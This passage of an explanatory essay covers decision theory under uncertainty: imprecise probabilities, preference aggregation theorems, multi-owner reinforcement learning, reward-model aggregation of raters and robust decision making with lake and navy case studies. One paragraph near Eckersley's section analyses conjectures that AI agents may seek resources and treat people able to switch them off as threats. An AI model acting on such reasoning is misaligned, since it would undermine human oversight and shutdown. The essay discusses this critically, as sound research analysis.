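Suppose the operator allows any probability of a dry year from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value. Each bet is worth 15 − 25 × 0.7 = −$2.50 at worst, so the operator refuses both and misses the certain $5 from taking them together. An operator who assumed one probability would never refuse both, because the bet on a wet year is worth taking if the probability of a dry year is below 0.6, and the bet on a dry year is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

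The operator can avoid the loss by looking ahead. Once the operator holds the first bet, taking the second raises the lowest expected value from −$2.50 to $5, so an operator who foresees this will accept both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximising minimum expected utility against Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong.

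Looking ahead has a drawback here too. The operator accepts the second bet after taking the first but refuses it after refusing the first, even though the operator stands to gain $15 or lose $10 from it in both cases. The first bet would make no difference to someone who values every dollar equally and uses a single probability. Whether it is irrational for the operator's choice to depend on the first bet is largely a question of whether hedging is reasonable.

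Keeping a range but acting on its midpoint is a flawed compromise, because the midpoints may not add up to 1. Suppose three hydrologists forecast a dry, normal or wet year, and each gives 0.6 to a different one and 0.2 to the other two. Each kind of year has a range of 0.2 to 0.6 and a midpoint of 0.4, so the midpoints add up to 1.2. An operator who used them as probabilities would be open to a Dutch book, like the one with tickets on a dry and a wet year. Elga originally wrote that the midpoint rule would make people bet as if they had exact probabilities, but he later accepted a counterexample from the philosopher Sarah Moss and concluded in a list of corrections that the rule was even worse than he had claimed.

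### Doubt within a single distribution

Considering only the lowest expected utility can also be too cautious. When the probability of a dry year lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a town following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keeps its reservoir half full, because this guarantees an expected utility of 50, while a full reservoir guarantees only 48. If the true probability is 0.6, a full reservoir would have had an expected utility of 62, so the town gives up 12 points.

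Supporters of a single distribution say that it can express doubt without this loss. Suppose one hydrologist puts the probability of a dry year at 0.4, another puts it at 0.6, and the operator thinks each is equally likely to be right. The operator's average is 0.5, so for a single year they would make the same choice as an operator who is sure that the probability is 0.5. After a dry year, however, the unsure operator raises the second hydrologist's probability of being right to 0.6 and the forecast for the next year to 0.52, while the sure operator's forecast stays at 0.5.

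The unsure operator also has a reason to investigate. Learning which hydrologist is right would raise the expected utility from 55 to 62, so a study is worth up to seven points. The operator who is sure would see no value in it.

Someone who wants more caution can still start from a prior over the hydrologists' forecasts. In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that calculates each option's expected utility under each forecast, applies a curved function to the results and averages them. With a square root as the curve, "keep full" scores about 54.8, slightly less than its plain average of 55, and still beats "keep half full". A stronger curve gives more weight to the bad forecast. Al-Najjar and Weinstein extend their objections to this rule because it too can produce Ellsberg's choices.

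A prior over models is most useful when the operator has some basis for the weights, such as the hydrologists' past forecasts. Without that basis, the decision can depend on a weight that nobody can justify. For example, the operator fills the reservoir if the second hydrologist's weight is 0.51 but keeps it low if the weight is 0.49. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Using a set of models without a prior avoids choosing weights, but the operator must still decide which hydrologists to include.

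## What if the people affected disagree about both facts and values?

The two hydrologists disagree about how likely a dry year is, but a single council decides what counts as a good result. The residents who depend on the dam may disagree about both. A controller that acts for all of them then has to combine their utility functions as well as their forecasts. The case for a single objective is strongest when the residents agree on a forecast and disagree only about what they want.

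### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members all use the same probabilities. Suppose the group and each of its members maximise expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options if every member is, and prefers one to the other if every member does. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result for a machine with several owners. If the owners use the same probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

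We can see why if we treat the first column of the dam table as a farmer's utilities and the second as a riverside shopkeeper's. Both residents prefer a coin toss between "keep full" and "keep low", which gives each an expected utility of 55, to "keep half full", which gives each 50, so the group must prefer the toss too. A group that maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of its values for the two options. At least one of those values must be as high as the average, so the group must rank at least one extreme above "keep half full", as a weighted sum does.

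A council that multiplies the two people's utilities would rank "keep half full" above the coin toss, and so impose a compromise when both people would prefer the toss. The same curved score looked reasonable when the columns represented the goals of a single council.

This is the strongest argument for giving a machine one objective when it serves many people, because it relies only on consistent choices and respect for unanimity. But it doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so somebody has to decide how the farmer's gains compare with the shopkeeper's. The economist Peter Diamond also objected in 1967 that the group may care about fairness. With equal weights, the coin toss scores the same as either extreme, yet it gives both residents a chance. A group that prefers the toss for this reason violates the independence axiom.

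### When the forecasts differ too

Suppose a farm and a fish hatchery share the reservoir's water equally. The council considers a plan that would give the farm some of the hatchery's water in a dry year and do the reverse in a wet year. Compared with equal shares, the farmer gains 1 unit of utility in a dry year and loses 1 in a wet year, while the hatchery owner loses 1 in a dry year and gains 1 in a wet year. The farmer believes the probability of a dry year is 0.9, and the hatchery owner believes the probability of a wet year is 0.9. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units, so both want the plan.

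The council gives the farmer's utility a weight of *a* and the hatchery owner's 1 − *a*, and uses its own probability *p* for a dry year. To the group, the plan is worth *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1 in a dry year and the negative of that in a wet year. Its expected value is

*p*(2*a* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1) = (2*a* − 1)(2*p* − 1).

With equal weights, this is zero for every *p*, because one person always loses what the other gains. The council is therefore indifferent to a plan that both people want.

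The council could give more weight to the farmer's utility and beliefs than to the hatchery owner's. If *a* and *p* are both 0.6, the plan is worth 0.04 and the council approves it. But another plan might give the farmer 1 in a dry year and −8 in a wet one, and the hatchery owner 1 in either. The farmer expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so both accept. The council values this plan at 0.6 × (0.6 − 3.2) + 0.4 = −1.16 and rejects it. If the farmer's utility has any weight, there will be a plan like this unless the council adopts the farmer's probability of 0.9. The same is true of the hatchery owner and 0.1. The council can't use both probabilities, so to respect every unanimous preference it must give one person's utility no weight.

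Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. They assumed that a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utilities only from its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any probability all its members share and never picks an option when every member prefers another. Under these conditions, one member's probabilities must determine the group's.

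Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 without requiring the group to handle beliefs and values separately. His theorem, summarised in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), assumes that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the members' beliefs and values differ enough to meet some technical conditions. If the group follows every unanimous strict preference, either its probabilities or its utilities must be the same as one member's. If the group must also be indifferent whenever every member is, and side with any member who has a strict preference when nobody has the opposite one, no group preference satisfies all the conditions.

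### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to Mongin, most writers on these theorems keep the requirement that the group be rational and give up the unanimity rule, which he thinks is mistaken anyway. In his example, a poor, traditional country must decide whether to build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the others love it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants it built, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

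He calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that a preference on its own gives an outsider no reason to rank one option above another, so the outsider has to look at the reasons behind it. In the bridge case, those reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the agreement doesn't settle the matter.

The water plan fits this description. The farmer thinks a dry year is likely and the hatchery owner thinks a wet one is, so both want the plan. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds, and the plan only moves water between them.

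One can object that a council should not stop adults from betting against each other. Mongin's argument is compatible with this objection, because he distinguishes judging an option better from accepting a decision. A council can doubt that a plan is an improvement and still carry it out after a unanimous vote.

Mongin considers a narrower rule, under which the group must respect a unanimous preference only if the members agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This removes the contradiction and allows non-dictatorial ways of combining the members' views. But he also shows that even agreement about probabilities can be misleading.

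A council should ask whether residents have shared what they know before it relies on their agreement, because people with different private information can all reach the same wrong conclusion. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. For someone who drew white, the total is even only if the other person also drew white, which has a probability of 0.1. If both drew white, both therefore answer that an even total is unlikely. The observer can infer from these answers that both drew white, since anyone who drew black would have said an even total was likely. The total is therefore two, which is even. The two people could have worked this out themselves if they had heard each other's answers.

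### Weights that follow the forecasts

A group can respect unanimity without ignoring anyone if it drops one of Savage's requirements, that an outcome has the same value in every state. The council could calculate each person's expected utility using that person's own forecast, then add the two. At equal weights, the water plan is then worth 0.8. In effect, the farmer's utility counts nine times as much as the hatchery owner's in a dry year and one ninth as much in a wet year.

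Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this means for a machine that serves two parties and acts many times. If its policy is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own forecasts, the weight on party *j* at any moment is proportional to

*w*<sub>*j*</sub> × *P*<sub>*j*</sub>(observations so far, given the machine's actions),

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the party's starting weight and *P*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. The machine must therefore shift weight towards whoever predicted better. If both parties have the same beliefs, the second factor is the same for both, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

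In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to sharing the cake, which gives them 20 each. No fixed weights produce this policy. Whatever the colour, a robot using fixed weights would give Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight were below one third, give it to Alice if her weight were above two thirds, and share it if her weight were in between.

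If the farm and the hatchery start with equal weights, one dry year changes the ratio of their weights to 9 to 1 in the farm's favour, and a second changes it to 81 to 1. The two hydrologists disagree less, giving a dry year probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so each dry year multiplies their ratio by only 1.5 and each wet year divides it by 1.5. After six dry years and four wet ones, their ratio is 2.25 to 1.

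An operator uses the same arithmetic to decide which hydrologist to trust, but here making a better forecast also gives a person's interests more weight. Critch compares this to settling a bet.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea with a simulated agent on a grid. One owner wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would slip. When every move succeeded, the agent started towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight successes in a row. Eight successes had a probability of 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.17 under the second owner's beliefs, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first owner's favour. When the researchers made the grid slippery,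 the agent's first move slipped. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover.

The losing owner may then want to end the arrangement. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the second owner would still expect at each point in the first run, and the estimate fell sharply once the agent turned away. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism on one small grid but doesn't test whether real owners would accept it.

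Critch lists several other difficulties. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't want to revise its own beliefs in response. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should learn from him instead of betting against him. Either party might also lie about its beliefs or goals to gain influence. And Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, because a machine that ignores one party completely can meet it.

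Mongin's objection applies here too, since the case for shifting weights depends on respecting the parties' unanimous preferences before the outcome is known. Giving the whole cake to one person produces a total utility of 30 and sharing it produces 40, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. An outsider who weighted both people equally would therefore share it, whichever single forecast they used. Critch sides with Alice and Bob on practical grounds, because two countries that can't agree on a joint machine may build rival ones, so it helps to offer each a deal that it considers good. That argument is persuasive for independent parties who can walk away, but much less so for a public dam, where a hatchery owner shouldn't lose a say over water because of two bad forecasts.

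### What one reward model does to disagreeing raters

Developers of language models combine the judgements of many people when they train a reward model. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits one score *r* to each answer. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>*j*</sub> − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

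If 60 per cent of raters choose the first answer and 40 per cent the second, the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. They would differ by the same amount if every rater were unsure and chose the first answer six times in ten, so the scores don't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

These reward models also don't reproduce Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose the 60 per cent only slightly prefer the first answer, the 40 per cent find it seriously harmful, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A sum of utilities could favour the second answer, but the reward model favours the first.

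Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues found in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, this training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score that depends on how often each option beats the others. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If raters compare all pairs equally often, an answer with more wins gets a higher score.

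Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank a detailed answer first, a brief one second and an evasive one third. The other 40 per cent rank the brief answer first, the evasive one second and the detailed one third. The detailed answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The brief answer wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the detailed answer and all of its comparisons with the evasive one. Its average is 70 per cent, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer the detailed answer. If the developer removed the evasive answer from the data, the detailed answer would come first.

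Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under a Borda count. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that some hidden difference between raters, or between the standards they applied, affects the result.

Mongin's problem can also affect reward models. Two raters from the country in his example might both prefer an answer that recommends the bridge, for opposite reasons, but the data would include only their choices. If a user then asks about a trade deal that is certain to change the country quickly, the two raters would want different answers, which a developer couldn't tell from the bridge comparison. A choice between two answers combines what raters think is true with what they think is good, but a developer could ask about each separately.

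Recent work suggests that the problem remains common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Most didn't define values and relied on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues write that current methods of training language models on preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, although they describe a recent turn towards methods that allow for several values. They also report that developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which could make it harder for people to dispute the values involved. Their sample favours often-cited papers from 2016 to 2024, and they studied what researchers wrote, not how reward models behaved.

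Adjusting the weights to the situation can create new conflicts with unanimity. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a scarce supply of insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot combines the verdicts of two moral theories, one based on consequences and one on rules, weighted by how many people support each. They argue that the robot should give the consequence-based theory less weight when it can't predict the consequences well. It can predict the result of saving the patient better than the result of saving the insulin, so the weights differ between the two actions.

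Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first theory scores two actions 10 and 9, and the second scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the first action. If the theories' weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action but equal for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 5, and the second action wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They think the reversal may be acceptable here, because the theories' shared ranking doesn't account for how reliable each score is. Critch's weights don't cause this reversal, because at any moment they are the same for every action.

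You also can't tell from a pooled score whose preferences went into it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should always ask who a system is aligned for, since developers, users, regulators and other affected people often want different things. A reward model may predict its raters' preferences perfectly and still serve other people badly. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage these conflicts continually, because better engineering alone can't remove them.

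### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further and argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have objective functions in the strict sense, whether designers write the function or a network learns it from people. He bases his argument on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, and particularly those of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, rather than on the theorems about combining beliefs.

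One of these results shows that four plausible principles conflict. Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 100, and consider these steps:

1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add a million people with a welfare of 1, which is low but still worth having. Nobody is worse off, so the result is no worse.
2. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone has 2. If there are enough badly off people, the gain in equality and in their welfare makes this at least as good.
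3. Raise everyone to 3, which is better.

The final population is therefore better than the original thousand. But the fourth principle requires some population with very high welfare, here the original thousand, to be at least as good as any population whose members all have very low welfare. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles, and an objective function always produces a complete ranking.

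Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because if only one does, the other three together imply an answer to it. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 25 per cent or higher. For a cycle with *n* steps, at least one is 1/*n* or higher.

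The mathematics is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Eckersley's. The theorem is about populations of different sizes, so it barely applies to a dam operator whose choices affect the same residents either way. It matters more for his other examples, such as a health service that divides money between treatments that extend life and treatments for infertility. Even there, the conflict is between the principles, so a human committee that ranked every option would face it too. Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the principles. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it.

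A system that leaves some comparisons open also still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the system assigns probabilities to rankings, it could act only when one option is likely enough to be best and otherwise ask for help. That is a sensible precaution, but a designer can also add it to a system with a single objective function by requiring approval whenever the top scores are close.

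Eckersley also offers two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, because they might interfere with the agents' plans. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful even with this exception. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with most goals, so an agent that is unsure which goal is right may still seek them. People who can switch the agent off could prevent it from achieving almost any goal, so they might well count as such a threat.

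## How does robust decision making choose without a single optimum?

People who disagree about the weather can sometimes still agree on a dam policy. One hydrologist might give a dry year a probability of 0.4 and want to keep the reservoir low, while another gives it 0.6 and wants to fill it. Keeping it half full scores 50 whether the year is wet or dry, so they could agree on that policy if 50 is good enough for the town. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) in the early 2000s to find such policies when there are thousands of possible futures.

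Lempert contrasts two kinds of analysis. In predict-then-act analysis, analysts assume that everybody will accept one forecast, often a computer's, and then use the computer to find the best action. Anyone who rejects the forecast has little reason to follow the recommendation. In agree-on-decision analysis, analysts start with the proposed actions and examine how each would turn out under different forecasts and goals. The parties have to agree on what to do next, but they can keep their own expectations and values.

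RDM tests a policy in futures that its supporters don't expect, so it can expose the spurious unanimity that Mongin warned about, where people want the same thing for contradictory reasons. The farmer and the hatchery owner both wanted the plan to move water between them, but testing it in both kinds of year would show that one of them loses in each.

### From a list of futures to a policy

An RDM study usually goes through these steps, often several times:

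1. The parties and the analyst list the uncertain factors outside their control, the policies they could adopt and the measures by which they will judge results. They also need a model that calculates the results of each policy.
2. A computer runs every policy through a large set of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. The analyst looks for the conditions in which each policy fails.
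4. The parties change a policy, or add a new one, to cope with those conditions, and the computer tests it again.
5. The analyst shows the trade-offs between the remaining policies, and the parties choose.

*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) puts the number of futures at a few hundred to several million. Analysts often draw them by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 1,000 futures, the computer divides the range of each factor into 1,000 equal slices, takes one value from each slice and combines the values of the different factors at random. The sample covers each factor's range evenly, even if some values are more likely than others.

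The third step, called scenario discovery, reduces thousands of results to a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. An algorithm searches for ranges of a few factors that contain many of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a dam policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The algorithm might find that it fails in 120 of the 150 futures in which autumn rain is at least a fifth above average and the gates open slowly. This description covers 60 per cent of the failures (its coverage), and 80 per cent of the futures that fit it are failures (its density). The hydrologists can then discuss whether such autumns are likely enough to worry about, without having to agree on a probability for everything else.

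The parties can revise the futures as well as the policies. *Institutional decision-making heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), gives the example of flood walls. A first round of analysis might suggest new wall layouts, or a different set of futures that better shows the differences relevant to the choice. Lempert describes a wider process, "deliberation with analysis", in which people also rethink their goals after seeing the results. Lempert and colleagues have applied RDM to the management of the Colorado River and to policies on abrupt climate change.

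### A minimum score for the dam

The parties need a minimum acceptable result before they can say that a policy fails. Suppose the town requires a score of at least 40 in both columns of the dam table. "Keep full" and "keep low" each score 20 in one column, so only "keep half full" qualifies, whether the columns represent objectives or kinds of year.

If the town requires 60 in both columns, no policy qualifies. RDM can therefore end without a recommendation, whereas maximising expected utility always produces one. The council then has to accept a lower minimum or find a better policy. For example, engineers might propose keeping the reservoir full but releasing water early when forecasters predict heavy rain. If this policy scored 75 in a dry year and 62 in a wet one, it would qualify.

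With thousands of futures, few policies are acceptable in all of them. Analysts therefore often measure a policy's robustness by the share of futures in which it meets the minimum. With a dry year and a wet year as the only two futures, the dam policies compare as follows:

| Minimum score | Keep full | Keep low | Keep half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 40 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
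| 60 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

"Keep half full" is the most robust policy if the minimum is 40 and the least robust if it is 60. The choice of minimum can therefore decide which policy a council adopts, even if the council picked the number casually.

Other measures of robustness use regret, or a percentile such as the result that a policy beats in 90 per cent of futures. Studies also differ in how they combine several objectives. A policy might provide enough water in 60 per cent of futures and enough flood safety in 60 per cent, yet provide both in only 20 per cent. This policy would look much more robust if an analyst reported the objectives separately than if the analyst required both.

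### Searching for policies instead of proposing them

Basic RDM depends on someone proposing good policies, which is hard when there are many objectives. In 2013, Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues, including Lempert, added an automatic search for policies and called the result many-objective robust decision making.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm. It begins with random policies, simulates each one and keeps those that no other policy dominates. It then creates new policies by combining and randomly altering those it kept, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because the algorithm works with many policies at once, one run can approximate the whole Pareto front, including any dents that a weighted sum would miss. The front is only approximate because the search may have missed better policies.

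The computer then tests these policies in a wider range of futures. But the search usually relies on one baseline future or one probability distribution. It may therefore discard a policy before the wider test because it does slightly worse than another on every objective under those assumptions, even if it is much safer in other futures.

### The lake that can't recover

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response*, applied this method to a hypothetical town beside a lake. The town's economy benefits from releasing phosphorus into the water, but too much phosphorus makes algae bloom and ends fishing and tourism. If *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the phosphorus level in year *t*, the next year's level is

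*X*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *X*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> + *X*<sub>*t*</sub>² / (1 + *X*<sub>*t*</sub>²) − 0.42*X*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the town's release and *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the natural inflow. The fraction is the phosphorus the lake recycles, mainly from its sediment, and the last term is the phosphorus it removes.

The recycling creates a tipping point. At a level of 0.4, the lake recycles 0.138 and removes 0.168, so the level falls if nothing new enters. At 0.7, it recycles 0.329 and removes only 0.294, so the level keeps rising even if the town stops polluting. Singh and colleagues set the critical level at 0.5.

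The town plans its releases for 100 years and can change them every five years, so a strategy is a list of 20 numbers. Singh and colleagues gave the town five objectives:

- high expected utility over the century, with later years counting less;
- a low average phosphorus level;
- high utility in the first year;
- high utility in the last 50 years, without counting later years less;
- high reliability, meaning the share of years in which the lake stays below the critical level.

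Utility in each year was 0.4 times the release minus 0.08 times the square of the phosphorus level, so it already included some of the harm from pollution.

Singh and colleagues first ignored all uncertainty and looked for the strategy with the highest utility. When they tested that strategy with random natural inflows, its reliability was only 11 per cent. They then maximised expected utility under a baseline distribution with an average natural inflow of 0.02. The resulting strategy kept the lake below the critical level 98 per cent of the time. Finally, they optimised all five objectives at once under the same distribution and found 399 strategies, with reliabilities of 99 to 100 per cent.

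They had no real townspeople to consult, so they picked three of the 399 to represent different preferences. The table compares these three with the expected-utility strategy under the baseline distribution, on a scale where 0 is roughly the worst result and 100 is roughly the best.

| Objective | Highest expected utility | Utility-focused | Compromise | Low phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low phosphorus | 0.8 | 11.9 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
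| Expected utility | 103.7 | 92.6 | 62.1 | 5.1 |
| First-year utility | 52.6 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 22.1 |
| Utility in last 50 years | 98.2 | 93.6 | 78.1 | 4.5 |
| Reliability | 0.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The expected-utility strategy is at one extreme, with nearly the worst phosphorus level. Its reliability score of zero represents 98 per cent reliability, because the scale covers only the narrow range between the strategies. A town that saw only this strategy wouldn't know that it could gain a third of the range in first-year utility by giving up about a tenth of the range in expected utility.

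Singh and colleagues then set three minimum requirements. The phosphorus level had to stay at or below three quarters of the critical level, reliability had to be at least 99 per cent, and expected utility had to be at least half that of the expected-utility strategy. In 10,000 futures drawn from the baseline distribution, the compromise and the utility-focused strategy met all three requirements every time. The low-phosphorus strategy never met all three because it produced too little economic benefit, and the expected-utility strategy never did because its reliability was about one percentage point too low.

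The wider test used nine distributions of natural inflow, with averages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and three amounts of variation for each average. Singh and colleagues drew 10,000 futures from each distribution, 90,000 in total. They also tightened the phosphorus requirement, since every strategy had met it easily. The compromise strategy still met the requirements in nearly all futures, and under it the lake tipped in only 2 of the 90,000, both after year 40. Under the expected-utility and utility-focused strategies, the lake tipped before year 20 in all 30,000 futures with the highest average inflow.

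A small change in inflow mattered so much because, according to the equation, the lake can absorb a steady total inflow of at most about 0.046 a year. The town can release about 0.026 if the natural inflow is 0.02, but only about 0.016 if it is 0.03. The expected-utility strategy kept average phosphorus at about 0.21, close to the level at which the lake absorbs the most, so it left almost no margin.

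Keeping the objectives separate wasn't enough to protect the lake. The wider test showed that the utility-focused strategy, which came from the five-objective search, failed in the same 30,000 futures as the expected-utility strategy. Singh and colleagues also found that strategies similar to the compromise could be much less robust, so a town can't assume that a small adjustment to a robust strategy is safe.

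The failure came at least partly from treating 0.02 as the only possible average inflow, so the result doesn't show that maximising expected utility must lead to collapse. The study didn't try maximising expected utility over all nine distributions together. A planner who did so, giving the highest average inflow a probability of one third, would also have seen the danger and might well have chosen a more careful strategy.

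Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that they varied the natural inflow but not the lake's removal rate or the utility function, and that their strategies couldn't respond to new measurements. They knew of no formal study of whether showing people such trade-offs changes their decisions.

### Which futures should guide the search?

If the search considers only one future, testing its results across many futures afterward may come too late. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three versions of the search on a similar lake problem. Their objectives were low peak pollution, high reliability, high utility and few abrupt changes in releases. They treated five quantities as deeply uncertain, including the lake's removal and recycling rates.

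The ordinary many-objective search used one reference future. The multi-scenario version repeated that search for four more futures in which the first policies had done badly. The third version, robust optimisation, tested every candidate in 50 futures during the search. It scored each objective by the share of those futures in which the candidate met the minimum for that objective, and looked for the Pareto front of these scores.

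Bartholomew and Kwakkel then tested all the resulting policies in 10,000 futures, pooled them and kept those that no other policy dominated on robustness. They did this for a fixed schedule of releases and for two kinds of rule that respond to the state of the lake.

| Search | Fixed schedule | Rule applied every ten years | Rule applied every year | Model evaluations for one full search, fixed schedule |
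|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 of 90 kept | 2 of 48 kept | 6 of 110 kept | 500,000 |
| Multi-scenario | 25 of 291 kept | 26 of 113 kept | 58 of 209 kept | 2,500,000 |
| Robust optimisation | 7 of 7 kept | 6 of 6 kept | 22 of 22 kept | 15,000,000 |

Nearly all the policies from the ordinary search dropped out, but none from robust optimisation did. Robust optimisation had an advantage because its search used the same kind of robustness score as the final test. For the fixed schedule, it also needed 30 times as many model evaluations as the ordinary search, and for the two rules it needed 50 times as many.

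Robust policies usually did worse in any particular future, a loss that researchers call the price of robustness. In the original reference future, fixed schedules from the ordinary search had a hypervolume of 0.283, compared with 0.268 for those from the multi-scenario search and 0.053 for those from robust optimisation. Policies that responded to the lake were more robust than fixed schedules, but they didn't clearly reduce the price of robustness.

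For the rule applied every ten years, the multi-scenario search did better than robust optimisation on pollution and reliability. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 sampled futures probably led robust optimisation to exploit the lake too aggressively. They recommend the multi-scenario search in general, and robust optimisation for fixed schedules when robustness is the clear priority. But the multi-scenario search has its own bias, because the analyst picks futures in which the first set of policies failed, and the new policies may fail in others.

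### Crews for a submarine fleet

In *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty*, Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026) applied two of these methods to a case based on the Royal Australian Navy. The navy plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s, and it must recruit and promote people years before it needs them as senior crew. The objectives were to have as many submarines as possible ready for operations and to spend as little as possible on surplus staff. The navy couldn't be sure how many people would leave each quarter or exactly when the new submarines would arrive.

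The ordinary search used best estimates for all these factors and found 28 strategies in about 24 hours of computing. Robust optimisation used 25 futures and found 29 strategies in about 225 hours. Turan and colleagues tested both groups in the same 20,000 futures and called a strategy robust if it kept an average of at least five submarines operational in at least 80 per cent of them. Only 6 of the 28 strategies from the ordinary search passed. All 29 from robust optimisation passed, and none fell below five submarines in any future.

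The best estimates of departure rates help explain the gap. For every group of staff whose departure rate was uncertain, the estimate was in the lower half of the range that Turan and colleagues later tested. For officers in two of the four ranks, it was the lowest value in the range. The ordinary search was therefore based on unusually high staff retention.

Scenario discovery on the ordinary strategies pointed to the same problem, with failures clustering where officers in the two lowest ranks left at high rates. The conditions it identified held in 62 per cent of the failures, and the strategies failed in 65 per cent of the futures that met those conditions. The navy could respond by recruiting more officers, promoting them sooner or raising their pay, and could watch departures for an early warning.

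Late deliveries hardly affected the number of operational submarines, but Turan and colleagues tested deliveries only up to six months early or late. A navy worried about a delay of several years would need to rerun the test with a wider range, because even 20,000 futures can't reveal a danger outside the ranges people set.

### Is robustness a single score in disguise?

Critics can object that RDM brings back the single number it was meant to avoid. Singh and colleagues calculate a strategy's robustness as

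(100 / *N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *N* is the number of futures and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the strategy meets every requirement in future *i* and 0 otherwise. Apart from the factor of 100, this is an expected utility. Each future has a probability of 1/*N*, every acceptable result has a utility of 1 and every unacceptable result has a utility of 0.

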